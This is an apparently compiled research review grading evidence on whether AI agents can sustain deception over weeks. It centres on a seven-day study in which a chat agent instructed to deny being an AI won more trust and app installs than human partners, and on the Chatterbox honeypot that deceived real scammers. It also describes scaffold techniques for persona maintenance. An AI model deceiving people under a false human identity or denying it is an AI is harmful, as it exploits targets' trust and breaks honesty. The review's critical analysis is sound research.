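# AI agents and sustained deception: the evidence on keeping a false identity, researching targets and social engineering over weeks

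## The claim, its parts and how the evidence is graded

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents write software, search the web and answer customers' questions. Researchers and AI developers have also suggested that an agent could deceive a particular person for weeks. It would present a false identity, research the person through public sources, tailor its messages to what it learned, and keep working towards something the person would refuse if they knew the truth.

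The wider practice, social engineering, means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that serves the deceiver. It is far older than language models, and much of it is quick. Spear phishing, for instance, uses a deceptive message written for one recipient, and it often succeeds or fails within hours. Slow deceptions, such as a fake romance or a fake job offer, have required people to write messages for weeks, which has limited the number of such deceptions. Judging whether agents lift that limit requires knowing what they have done, for how long and with whose help.

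### Four abilities in one claim

The claim that AI agents can sustain a deception for weeks involves four abilities, and most confusion about the evidence comes from treating a result on one of them as a result on all four.

A persona is an invented identity, with a name, history and manner, that an agent or a person presents as real. Persona maintenance means keeping that identity consistent and believed by the other party over the whole period of contact. An agent can do one without the other, since a perfectly consistent persona may still convince nobody. Target research is the gathering of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information about a person or organisation from publicly available sources. Tailored messages use that information, and researchers usually score them by click-through rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a message, or by compliance rate, the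 share of people who do what the other party asks. The last ability, pursuing a goal over time, is probably the hardest to test. It requires the agent to keep to one aim across days, time its requests, and resume the conversation after a silence or a refusal.

Good results on separate tests of the four abilities would still not show that an agent can combine them. Suppose an agent succeeds at each ability in 80% of attempts. If the failures are independent, all four succeed together in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts. If the failures always fall on the same attempts, the figure is 80%. If they never coincide, it is only 20%, because each ability fails in a different 20% of attempts. The separate test results are consistent with any of these figures.

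Experiments on ordinary office and software tasks show that an agent's success rate on a whole task is hard to predict from its success rate on the parts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured agents on chains of software requests in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The model gpt-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, which predicts success on about 35% of twenty-segment chains if segments fail independently. The observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading of a chain skips some checks that the single segments had to pass, but part of it seems to be real competence. Other work points the opposite way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that agents that execute the large majority of individual steps correctly frequently fail the whole task. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), among runs that met at least 80% of their local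 goals, success on the whole task fell from 92.1% to 65.7% as the workload grew about sixteenfold. Some of those runs failed because agents submitted accurate results from an earlier step that broke a requirement that applied later.

None of these tasks involves deceiving anyone, and deception adds a difficulty because the four abilities interfere with each other. A detail from target research makes a message more persuasive, but it may also commit the persona to a shared acquaintance whom the target can telephone. A request that advances the goal gives the target a reason to doubt the persona. Only testing the whole sequence on people can show how these effects balance. Security testers already do something similar with computer networks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models through a 32-step attack on a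 simulated corporate network, where they had to chain different skills in order.

### How a scaffold carries a model across days

A language model works on a limited stretch of text at a time, its context window, and on its own it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The quality of its recall also declines as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. What makes a multi-day agent possible is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, timing and instructions. (Many engineers say "harness" for the same thing.)

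When the conversation grows too long, the scaffold has the model summarise it and starts a new context window with the summary. The scaffold also saves notes in files outside the window and pastes the relevant ones back in later. On the sixth day of a correspondence, the model receives a description of the persona, a summary of the previous five days, the most recent messages and an instruction to reply, so it can write as though it remembered the earlier exchange. A timer in the scaffold triggers this process.

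In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) separate three properties that are often confused in casual discussion: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information persists between sessions. The distinction matters for deception because three weeks of short messages might fit into one modern context window with room to spare. Deception over that period therefore depends less on a very large window than on memory that lasts between sessions and a sense of elapsed time, which only the scaffold can supply.

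Such memory loses information, and the other party may not notice at once. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 simulated sessions. Where the model kept its own notes, gpt-4o-mini had lost 76% of the stored facts by session 50, compared with 9% for the newer gpt-6-luna and 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. With a scaffold that repeatedly condensed everything into a summary, however, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 60% of the facts, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 22%. Systems that stored the raw history and searched it lost nothing, but as similar entries accumulated, they more often returned a fact about the wrong person, which in a deception could mean asking a target about someone else's children. Direct questions also overstated how well agents remembered, since accuracy dropped when an agent needed the same fact during a task.

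These sessions used generated dialogue, so fifty of them are not equivalent to fifty days. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) comes closer to real duration because it covers a software project that ran for months. In three consecutive sessions of that project, the agent proposed building the same subsystem, although it already existed and the design documents were in view.

Two papers on "persona drift" measure how models move away from their default character, the helpful assistant, rather than from an invented one. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift across 23 models in long coding sessions and found that summarising the history did not reliably reset it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed near their default character when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it in emotional and philosophical conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. An agent posing as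 a friend would have many emotional conversations, but it is unclear whether this drift would damage its invented persona or make it more convincing. The earlier studies that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews are more relevant because they concern roles and constraints that a user assigns, and one of them found significant drift within as few as eight rounds. However, they measure consistency with instructions, not whether a person continues to believe the persona.

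A result therefore applies to a specific combination of model and scaffold. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. The company warns that such fixes become outdated as models improve. So a failure from 2025 may be weak evidence about an agent of late 2026, and a success does not automatically carry over to a different scaffold.

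### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

A controlled experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause, because the researchers decide who meets an agent and who meets a human. Its usual weakness is the setting, since volunteers have agreed to take part, often reply because the instructions tell them to, and have very little to lose. Testers of hacking agents face a similar problem. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities have outgrown the simpler settings, although tests against active defenders are far more expensive and depend on how good the defenders are.

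In a field experiment, the targets behave as they normally would, but the researchers have less control. They may not know who answered, whether a reply came from a person, or what else the target read that week. They also can't ask for consent beforehand without revealing the deception, an ethical problem that controlled experiments can at least reduce.

A logged incident is an event that nobody designed as a test but that left a record, such as a series of public posts. One good log can prove that something happened outside a laboratory, but it cannot establish a success rate because nobody counted the failed attempts. It may also omit what the agent's operator did in the background.

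AI developers publish reports on the misuse of their own services, and these can be large. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such reports omit operators who escaped detection and those who ran an open model on their own machines, and outsiders can seldom check how the company classified what it saw. Figures from security vendors have the additional problem that vendors sell protection against the threats they measure. An estimate of how much phishing AI now writes means little unless the vendor explains how it distinguished AI text from human text.

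Simulations, in which a second model plays the victim, are tempting because they are cheap, harm nobody and can run thousands of times. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review how well simulated participants match people. In the largest comparison they cite, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans, and they tended to exaggerate the size of effects. A method that finds most effects whether or not they exist is a poor way to test whether a particular trick works. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploring ideas, but for confirming them only when it is combined with human data and statistical correction. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which re-runs published human experiments on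 model agents, likewise found that the agents did not fully match human behaviour.

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) simulates the kind of attack at issue here. Its stated limits are that the attackers pose only as recruiters, funding agencies or journalists, that they do no long-term research on the target, and that the models are prone to sycophancy. The sycophancy probably inflates the attackers' success, since a victim biased towards agreement is easier to deceive.

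Expert forecasts, including those of agents that run whole operations for weeks or months without oversight, are reasoned guesses about the future. They may well be right, but they are not observations of what they predict, even when forecasters agree.

### The four grades

Terms like "moderate confidence" mean very little without defined criteria, a problem American intelligence agencies have had for years. NIU (2024), a critique from the US National Intelligence University based on information up to April 2019, reports that most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on the criteria for each. The 2007 directive requiring analysts to state their confidence did not define it, and "moderate" appeared to become the default. The government has since revised its standards, most recently in June 2023 according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

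The grades that follow are this reference's own judgement, and the sources themselves do not use them.

- High: independent teams agree, or someone has measured the thing directly on a large scale.
- Moderate: one sound study or one well-logged incident supports the claim.
- Low: the evidence is small, indirect, or comes from a party with an interest in the answer.
- Not demonstrated: the claim rests on inference only.

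A study is sound if it observed the outcome directly, included a comparison group if the claim is comparative, and had enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. Whether a study counts as "small" therefore depends on the claim. Thirty people may be enough to show that an agent fooled most of them, but far too few to show that it beat a human by ten percentage points. A developer's report counts as a well-logged incident only if outsiders can check the record.

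Grades apply to claims rather than papers, so a single paper may earn several. A grade measures how good the grounds for a claim are, not how likely the claim is. NIU insists that these are distinct, though related, judgements. A claim can be quite likely and still get the bottom grade, "not demonstrated". Extrapolations, meaning claims about longer periods, other targets or newer models than those observed, start in that grade however plausible they sound.

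### Three facts to record for every case

Elapsed time is the calendar time from first to last contact, not the time the agent spends working. An agent that sends two messages a day for three weeks has an elapsed time of 21 days and perhaps a few minutes of work. Elapsed time also differs from the "time horizon" in reports on AI progress, which, as Chen and colleagues explain, is the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Completing a twelve-hour programming task in one sitting is not evidence that an agent can wait several days before its next action.

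Human involvement in an operation can range from none, through approving steps or repairing errors, to running it. In November 2025 Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty targets and, according to Just Security, had automated 80 to 90% of the operation. That figure relies on Anthropic's word and doesn't show what the remaining 10 to 20% was. If people chose the targets and made the important decisions, the agent was much less independent than the percentage suggests.

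The strength of the evidence also depends on how much reason the target had to be suspicious. People who know that a chat partner may be a machine look for signs of one. The 22 participants in the seven-day study reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) received no such warning. Volunteers may even be more trusting than strangers would be, because a university has vouched for the partner. Their belief is therefore weaker evidence than that of a finance officer who has had fraud training and receives an unexpected message.

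### One result, two grades

An invented case shows how the rules work. A university team recruits 30 volunteers for a study of online friendship. Each volunteer chats by text for five days with one agent, which plays a persona the team wrote, and the volunteer must reply at least once a day. The team doesn't warn the volunteers that they might be talking to an AI. The agent's scaffold crashes twice, and a researcher restarts it. On the last day, the team asks each volunteer whether their chat partner was a person or a machine, and 24 of the 30 say it was a person.

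Five days elapsed, humans were involved only to repair errors, and the volunteers had little reason to be suspicious. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 80% result is about 63% to 90%, so even the lower end is a majority.

In one sound study, this agent, with people on hand to restart it, kept up a persona that most unwarned volunteers believed through five days of text chat. The evidence for the narrow claim that it can do this is therefore graded "moderate". If a few of the volunteers had said they would have lent their partner money, their remarks would be "low" evidence that the agent could obtain money, because they would be few and would not show that anyone had actually lent it.

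The broad claim, that agents can deceive chosen targets for weeks, is graded "not demonstrated" on the same result. The team supplied the volunteers, so the agent did not research anyone. It could tailor its messages only to what the volunteers typed, and its only goal was to keep the conversation going. The volunteers were obliged to answer, and the study lasted five days, not three weeks. Repeating it with 3,000 volunteers could raise the narrow claim's grade to "high" but would not change the broad claim's grade.

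## A seven-day test of a chat agent posing as a person

The closest real counterpart to that invented study is an experiment that Gressel and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. The chats took place in early 2025, according to the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026).

The experiment studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text, often for months, and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed people from scam compounds, divide the fraud into three stages: making contact, building trust and taking the money. They simulated the second stage, which takes the most labour, and ended with a harmless request instead of a theft.

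### Two partners, one of them an agent

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and connected networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 withdrew before the main study ended. The results therefore cover 22 people (14 women and 8 men) from 12 countries, aged from 18 to over 65. Most had a bachelor's or master's degree.

The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and gave each of them two partners to text on WhatsApp for seven days, one a person and the other the agent. The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, by text only, and received a modest payment only if they completed all seven days and a final survey. The partners messaged first and introduced themselves as part of the study team.

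The human partners came from the same university. They had six hours of training over two days, received feedback after the pilot, and did the chatting as part of their regular work. The human partners and the chat agent followed the same seven-day agenda, which the researchers drew from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. All conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app.

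Every participant met both partners, so each person serves as their own comparison. This is a strength in such a small study, because someone who trusts people easily will tend to give both partners high scores, and such differences in temperament largely cancel out.

The agent ran on two commercial models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its messages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the chats, handled other management tasks and took over during outages. The scaffold gave the agent a fixed backstory, including a job, a family and hobbies. Each morning it assembled new instructions from that backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. It paced the replies instead of sending them instantly. After a long silence, a model judged whether the participant seemed open to more conversation, and if so, the agent messaged them to restart it. The researchers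 instructed the agent to deny being an AI.

People wrote the agent's persona, agenda and final request before the first message. During the week, staff reviewed the chats twice a day for signs of distress and could have stopped a conversation, but never had to. Gressel and colleagues call the agent autonomous and don't describe anyone approving or rewriting its messages. The agent did no research on its targets, so everything it knew about them came from the chat.

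### What the participants thought of the agent

Participants rated both partners before they learned that one was an AI, so the discovery could not colour their scores. The survey used shortened and adapted versions of established scales, with answers from 1 to 5. Gressel and colleagues tested the difference between the two partners on each scale:

| Measure | Effect size, in favour of the agent | p |
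|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in an online setting | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall trust (average of the scales) | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people trusted the two partners equally. The conference paper labels the effect sizes "r", the usual symbol for a correlation, but the numbers fit Cohen's d_z, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Multiplying d_z by the square root of the number of pairs gives the test statistic. For overall trust, 0.637 × √22 ≈ 2.99, which corresponds to the printed p of 0.007. The same calculation also matches the printed p-values in the other four rows.

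Greenberg reports average scores of 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the human partner. Dividing the gap of 0.47 by 2.99 gives a standard error of about 0.16, and so a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.80 points. The direction of the difference is fairly certain, but its size could be anything from slight to most of a point on a five-point scale.

The results for reliableness and online trust missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This is weak evidence that the agent had no advantage there, because a test with 22 pairs would detect a true effect of 0.4 well under half the time. The content of the questions may also matter. The emotional questions asked whether participants could talk freely to the partner and confide in them, and an attentive chat model is well suited to score highly on these. The reliableness questions asked about keeping promises and turning up to a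 planned meeting, which participants had little chance to judge from a week of texting. One of the three online-trust questions asked whether the participant's opinions on WhatsApp matched their opinions in real life, which hardly depends on the partner.

Running five tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. A simple correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. The results for overall and emotional trust still meet it, but the result for connection does not.

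Most participants also sent the agent between 70% and 80% of their messages, or 2.3 to 4 times as many as they sent the human partner. Gressel and colleagues understate the difference when they describe it as nearly twice as many. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects preference, because the agent restarted lapsed conversations and a partner who writes more often generally gets more replies. But one participant called the agent's company "almost addictive", which suggests that persistence was not the whole explanation.

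### Slips, doubts and the final guess

The agent made serious mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it already knew. Such errors are unsurprising in a scaffold that relies on daily summaries. The agent apologised for being forgetful, and participants accepted this.

People believed the persona even though it was inconsistent. People forget things too, so its memory lapses didn't suggest a machine. The agent's strengths did arouse suspicion. Some participants briefly doubted it because it seemed to know so much, and one because its answers were so caring. That participant asked whether it was using AI to write its replies, was given an innocent explanation about work, and dropped the matter. Nearly all the doubters decided they were talking to a person. According to Greenberg, only one participant concluded without help that the partner was an AI.

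After the survey, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. If all 22 had guessed at random, about 11 would have been right, and the chance of 20 or more being right would have been about 1 in 16,500.

Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. That explains why people felt they should have noticed, but not why they were accurate, because they knew only that there was an AI, not which partner it was. They must have remembered something useful from the chats. The wording of the disclosure may have helped a little, since it described the AI as designed to build trust, which might have pointed to the warmer partner. More likely, the agent was quite recognisable to anyone who had a reason to ask whether they were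 talking to an AI, but for seven days almost nobody asked, so the deception depended heavily on the absence of a warning.

After the full reveal, the survey also asked participants how convinced they had been that the agent was human. The paper's results section doesn't report their answers. Hindsight would have affected the answers, but they would still be the study's most direct measure of whether participants believed the agent was human.

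### Ten people against four

On the seventh day, 46% of participants complied with the agent's request and 18% with the human partner's. Among 22 people, these must be ten (45.5%) and four. Gressel and colleagues count those who complied with a request to download and try the app, while Greenberg writes of people who agreed to download it, which is a weaker act.

Percentages from so few people carry wide margins. A standard way to calculate them is the Wilson interval. For a proportion p among n people, its limits are

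(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten of 22 the formula gives 46% ± 19 points, or about 27% to 65%. For four of 22 it gives 23% ± 16 points, or about 7% to 39%. (The centre shifts towards 50% because the method allows for the smallness of the sample.) Among people like these volunteers, then, the agent's true compliance rate might be little more than a quarter or nearly two thirds.

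The overlap between the two intervals, from 27% to 39%, doesn't show whether the agent did better, because each interval was calculated separately although the same 22 people produced both percentages. People who installed both apps or neither don't help show which partner was more persuasive, so McNemar's test compares only those who complied with one partner and refused the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have complied with the human as with the agent, and the test measures how surprising their actual split would be in that case. It requires the number of people who complied with both partners, which the paper doesn't report.

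That number must lie between zero and four, since only four people complied with the human partner. There are five possibilities:

| Complied with both | Only with the agent | Only with the human | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the second row, for example, 12 people complied with only one partner, and they split nine to three. Twelve coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if everybody who complied with the human partner also complied with the agent. That is quite possible, because some people will install anything a friendly stranger suggests. The exact test is also rather cautious with small numbers, and a common adjustment, the mid-p, would bring the fourth row below 0.05 as well.

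Gressel and colleagues call the agent's compliance "significantly higher", but they report neither a statistical test nor the paired counts needed to check this. Without those counts, the gap of 27 percentage points is suggestive. A true advantage would produce a gap of about this size in a sample this small, but in most rows of the table chance could also explain it. If the true pattern resembled the middle row, a repeat of the study would need about 46 people to finish, roughly twice as many as here, to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

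### Other explanations for the gap

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, cites the 46% and 18% compliance rates as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". But even if the difference is not due to chance, several features of the seven-day test's design could have produced it.

The most damaging flaw is that the two partners asked for different things. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped build and that it had begun mentioning on the fifth day. Trying an app that a friend worked on does that friend a favour, which playing a puzzle game does not. Some people also don't want another game on their phone. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests from both partners would have made participants suspicious. That justifies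 using two apps, but not giving the same app to the same kind of partner every time. If the agent had recommended the game to half of the participants and the productivity app to the other half, and the human partner had done the reverse, the effect of the apps would have balanced out. Without that swap, nobody can separate the agent's persuasiveness from the appeal of its request.

The human side of the comparison was also weak. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked the months of experience of real scammers and the desperation of people forced into the work, so their results probably underestimate what a criminal group can do. The significance tests also account for differences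 between participants but not between human partners. The description of the partners doesn't give their number, and if there were only a few, one dull or busy partner could have lowered the scores of many participants.

Ten of the 32 people who started did not finish. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of time or interest and report no harm to anyone. Anyone who left stopped chatting with both partners at once, so the withdrawals don't obviously favour the agent, but the people who remained were those willing to keep chatting. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, compliance would have been 31% for the agent and 13% for the human. If all ten had instead done only what the human asked, which is very unlikely, 14 people would have complied with the human and 10 with the agent. A target who loses interest also counts as a failure here, because a scammer cannot take money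 from someone who has stopped replying.

The requirement to chat for 15 minutes a day hides the same kind of failure among those who stayed. Gressel and colleagues reply that participants often exceeded the minimum, but they accept that the rule prevents any conclusion about the first contact, when many real targets drop out. The payment for finishing the week adds to the problem. So does the introduction of each partner as part of the study team, which meant that participants never had to decide whether to answer an unexpected message from a stranger.

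It also affects how to read the final request. Participants had almost nothing to lose by installing a harmless app, and they could reasonably have assumed that a member of the study team would not send anything dangerous. Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates reflect "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". A more realistic test was impossible because no ethics review board would let researchers take participants' savings.

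There is some evidence that people can prefer an AI's advice without acting on it when money is involved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with real money in which 572 people considered how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, either alone or in discussion with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. They liked the AI's advice better, but neither adviser changed how much they decided to give. Unlike in the seven-day test, participants knew whether their adviser was a machine and had not spent a week befriending it. Still, the result is a reason not to use trust scores to predict payments.

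Gressel and colleagues argue that using a university sample biased the results against the agent. Their participants were probably more comfortable with technology than the usual victims of such scams, so more vulnerable people might be even easier to deceive. That may be right, but the trust that a university study inspires probably affected the results more than who the participants were.

Seven days is short for a fraud that often takes months. The researchers chose the limit to keep participants from becoming strongly attached to someone who did not exist. They add that in real operations the trust-building stage often only has to prepare the victim for a handover to a senior scammer, which may require less than a lasting relationship. The experiment has no data on whether its one-week result would hold over six weeks.

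### Newer models and longer tests

The models in the experiment are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest thing to an update covers only the agent's denial that it was an AI. In the original paper, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 play the persona, then tested each model with five direct questions or challenges about whether it was an AI, repeating each one 20 times. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission.

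The researchers later repeated the test on newer models, and by July 2026 the results were more mixed. Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical. When the questioner simply asked whether they were bots, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude in none. A suspicious person is more likely to ask that question than to make an ethical argument, so the practical improvement is smaller than it first looks.

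Anthropic told Greenberg that the study does not reflect its current safeguards, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, whereas their agent only made friendly conversation. Both statements can be true, but the 97% figure is Anthropic's own measurement of its own model.

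Independent evidence from a much larger sample supports the claim that an AI can win more affection than a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 492 students. Participants spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Their analysis suggests that the AI encouraged closeness by disclosing more about the supposed author in its answers. When participants believed they were dealing with an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter answers.

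This study was even less like a real deception than the seven-day test. Google's PaLM 2 had written all the AI answers in advance, in February 2024, and the human answers came from students in a laboratory who had about 90 seconds for each. Neither the model nor the students could respond to anything the participant wrote. The study supports the finding on emotional trust, at least at the start of an acquaintance, but it does not test whether an agent can keep up a persona from one day to the next.

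Turing tests, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by text, are similarly brief. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5, playing a persona, to be human in 73% of games. In the seven-day study, by contrast, 20 of 22 people identified the agent. The comparison is loose because the models and scaffolds differed, but one possible reason for the difference is that a week of conversation provides far more evidence than a short game. A persona may become easier to recognise over time, once somebody is looking for it.

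*Identity from the Outside* (2026), which sets out a research programme on AI copies of real people, notes that Turing tests last only minutes and reports no known experiment on how detection changes as conversations get longer. It proposes one, with conversations lasting from ten minutes to six months.

Longer trials of human contact with chatbots have used openly artificial chatbots, so participants did not have to believe a false identity. Participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of a companion chatbot with daily word games over 21 days. These trials show that researchers can run such contact for three or four weeks, with reminders.

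Tests of newer models on fraud itself have not used human victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a dishonest seller in an online marketplace, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of 1,200 conversations. The result indicates how readily the models play the part, which bears on whether an operator could build an agent like this one today. It cannot show whether people would believe the agent, since no people took part and a single sale is a much shorter task than a week of friendship.

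### Grades for the two claims

The claim that an agent can keep up a persona for a week gets a moderate grade because one study observed it directly and the claim needs no comparison with a human. If 21 of 22 participants failed to unmask the agent on their own, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 78% to 99%. Even if all ten people who withdrew had seen through it, the figure would be 21 of 32, or 66%. The grade covers text chat between unwarned volunteers who had agreed to talk and an agent whose backstory and agenda people had written. It does not extend to people who have been told that an AI may be present, because the 20 correct answers at the end suggest that such people could identify the agent.

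The claim that the agent outperforms human operators gets a low grade. Its strongest support is the higher emotional trust in the agent. That finding alone would deserve a moderate grade if the claim covered only these briefly trained partners, and the work of Kleinert and colleagues makes it more credible. The compliance result is much weaker because it rests on ten people against four, lacks the paired counts and compares two different requests. "Human operators" also includes experienced scammers, and no one has yet tested an agent against them.

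## Chat agents that keep real scammers talking

Chat agents have been used to deceive experienced scammers. *Victim as a Service*, by Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2025), describes Chatterbox, a system in which a language model poses as potential victims and chats with the people who try to defraud them. It is a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that defenders can study them. The researchers built it because complete transcripts of slow scams such as pig butchering (also called romance-baiting) are very hard to obtain.

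The scammers did not know they were in a study, were not paid to take part, and could leave at any time. The longest conversation lasted 46 days.

### How Chatterbox plays a victim

The researchers created 37 personas, aged from their thirties to their seventies, and gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. Software kept the accounts active by liking and reposting popular content. Strangers started every conversation.

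Each persona had a fixed biography, including family, work and finances, and rules for how to behave, such as how quickly to open up. The scaffold gave the model all of this for every reply. It also marked each message with the time and platform, and added the current time in the persona's supposed home town. In pilot runs without those labels, the model wrote "good morning" in the evening and ignored silences lasting days.

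Spokoyny and colleagues don't mention using daily summaries like those in the seven-day test. They probably didn't need them, because even the longest conversation, at 487 messages, would fit in a modern context window.

In 63.4% of conversations, the scammer asked to move to another messaging service. Chatterbox could only use WhatsApp, so the persona turned down other services and proposed WhatsApp instead, which many scammers accepted. The scaffold then linked the new chat to the old one so that the model kept the context.

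Photos were harder to handle. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations, often to check that the persona was real. The researchers had prepared a few synthetic photos of each persona, but the system could send them only on WhatsApp, where it met 83.7% of requests. Across all conversations, it sent a photo in 9.4%, fewer than half of those in which the scammer asked for one. When scammers sent photos or voice notes, other models converted them to text for the chat model.

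Chatterbox couldn't make voice or video calls, and the paper doesn't report how often scammers asked for one. They may rarely have asked, since a call could also expose them through their poor English or foreign accent. A wary target has no such reason to avoid a call, which is one of the simplest ways to check a stranger's identity.

One 28-day conversation from the pilot shows how these parts worked together. A self-described Ukrainian beautician wrote to "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, and after five days asked to change platforms. On WhatsApp the scammer checked in daily, asked for and received a photo, and gradually brought up bitcoin. By day 12 they were pressing Jason to install a trading app. The scammer wrote "I'm very worried about you" after the researchers eventually broke off contact without installing the app.

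### How much people helped

A human reviewer decided whether to answer each new contact and picked the opening reply from a short list. A reviewer also had to approve the first ten interactions with each scammer, partly to drop anyone who had contacted a persona innocently. After that, a reviewer could let the model reply automatically, but the software required another check after every ten further messages from the scammer, or sooner if the scammer wanted a photo or a change of platform. At each check, the reviewer could approve or edit the model's reply, choose an alternative or write a new one. The university's ethics board approved the deception and waived the need for consent.

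These checks covered much of a typical conversation. Scammers sent about two messages for every one from the agent, so a conversation of 26 messages, roughly the median, contained about nine replies from the agent. If "interactions" means the agent's replies, people approved all nine. If it means the scammer's messages, people approved about the first five replies. Either way, a person was checking the agent's replies early on, when a scammer is most likely to be deciding whether the target is real.

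The paper doesn't report how many replies the reviewers changed. *Send to which account?* (2025), the closest comparison, reports that human operators accepted about 70% of a model's replies in a separate five-month deployment against real scammers. At that rate, if acceptances were independent, only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) of ten-reply stretches would need no intervention. Many of the rejected replies may have been clumsy rather than disastrous, and Chatterbox's model may have done much better, but its reviewers could still have done a great deal of work that the paper doesn't report.

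### What the seven weeks recorded

Chatterbox ran from 7 July to 25 August 2025. The researchers analysed only conversations of at least ten turns, so the averages leave out scammers who lost interest or became suspicious almost at once.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that contacted a persona | 4,725 |
| Accounts the system talked to | 568 |
| Conversations in the platform breakdown | 765 |
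| Messages per conversation | Median about 26, mean 44.3, maximum 487 |
| Elapsed time | Median over 3.5 or over 5 days, mean 7.8, maximum 46.3 |
| Conversations in which the scammer decided the persona was fake | Not reported |
| Conversations that the scammer abandoned | Not reported |
| Replies that people edited or replaced | Not reported |

The figure of 765 is the sum of the paper's counts for each platform. Combining the platforms' average conversation lengths using these counts gives the overall mean of 44.3 messages, so 765 is probably the number of conversations behind the other averages. It is higher than the number of accounts because some scammers approached more than one persona. The paper gives two different medians for elapsed time, in separate passages, without explaining the discrepancy.

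Most of the conversations did not last for weeks. Their mean length was 7.8 days, so at most 37% of them could have reached 21 days (7.8 ÷ 21), and the true share is probably much smaller. But the deployment lasted only seven weeks, which may have cut some conversations short. The 46-day conversation must have begun in the first few days and may still have been going when the deployment ended.

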